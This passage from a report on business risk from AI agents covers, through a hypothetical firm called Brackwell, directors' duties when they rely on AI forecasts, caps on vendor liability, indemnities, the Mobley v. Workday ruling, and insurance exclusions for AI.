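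Relying on an AI forecast without examining it could fail the same test. Suppose Brackwell's board buys a competitor because the agent forecasts revenue of $6.0 million a quarter, and no director asks how accurate its past forecasts were. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, and on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. A forecast that the finance chief has checked and presented fits this description much better than the agent's raw output, because software is not an officer, employee or expert. A director might still argue that the raw forecast is a company record.

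Trusting the agent can be reasonable, since backtests may show that it forecasts better than anyone at Brackwell. But executives may not be asking for that evidence. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that in a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, twice the share among other employees. Brackwell's directors could protect themselves by reading one page a quarter on the forecast's bias, recent incidents and changes to the model, and by recording their questions in the minutes.

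Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, but not for bad faith. The finance chief has less protection. The charter can excuse officers only from claims that shareholders bring for themselves, not from claims by the company or on its behalf. The law on relying on reports also mentions only directors.

### What the vendor and insurers will pay

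Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Suppose Brackwell paid $60,000 a year for the agent under such a contract. When the agent misapplied the renewal rule and gave away $500,000 in discounts, the vendor would have owed at most $60,000, and perhaps nothing if a court treated the discounts as lost profits. Brackwell would also have had to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the contract has no accuracy guarantee.

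A vendor can fairly reply that it can't risk $500,000 for a $60,000 fee, especially when the customer writes the instructions. Brackwell could ask for a higher liability cap for losses from causes the vendor controls, such as data breaches and unannounced model changes. If such a loss had a 1% chance each year, the extra $440,000 of protection would be worth about $4,400 a year. Brackwell's own limit of $50,000 a week on renewal discounts protects it more, because it prevents most of the loss.

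An indemnity is a promise to cover claims by third parties. AI vendors often give an indemnity for copyright claims, but that indemnity wouldn't cover Brackwell's own loss on discounts, and may not cover a customer's claim about a false promise. Third parties can sometimes sue the vendor directly. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

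Insurance is also narrower than many managers probably assume. Brackwell's three cases would fall under different policies, if any:

- Losing the car-parts maker is an ordinary business loss, which standard policies don't cover.
- A professional liability policy might cover the bottling plant's claim over a misleading email, but usually not the cost of honouring a discount.
- A directors' and officers' policy might cover an investor lawsuit over the $6.0 million guidance, but usually not proven deliberate fraud.

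Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions would matter more if the agent defamed a competitor than if it offered a discount. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that include directors' and officers' cover, which could leave Brackwell's executives to pay for their own defence if investors sued over an AI forecast. Other insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re, for example, has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised since 2018. Before it renews its policies, Brackwell should describe the three cases to its broker and ask for a written answer on each.
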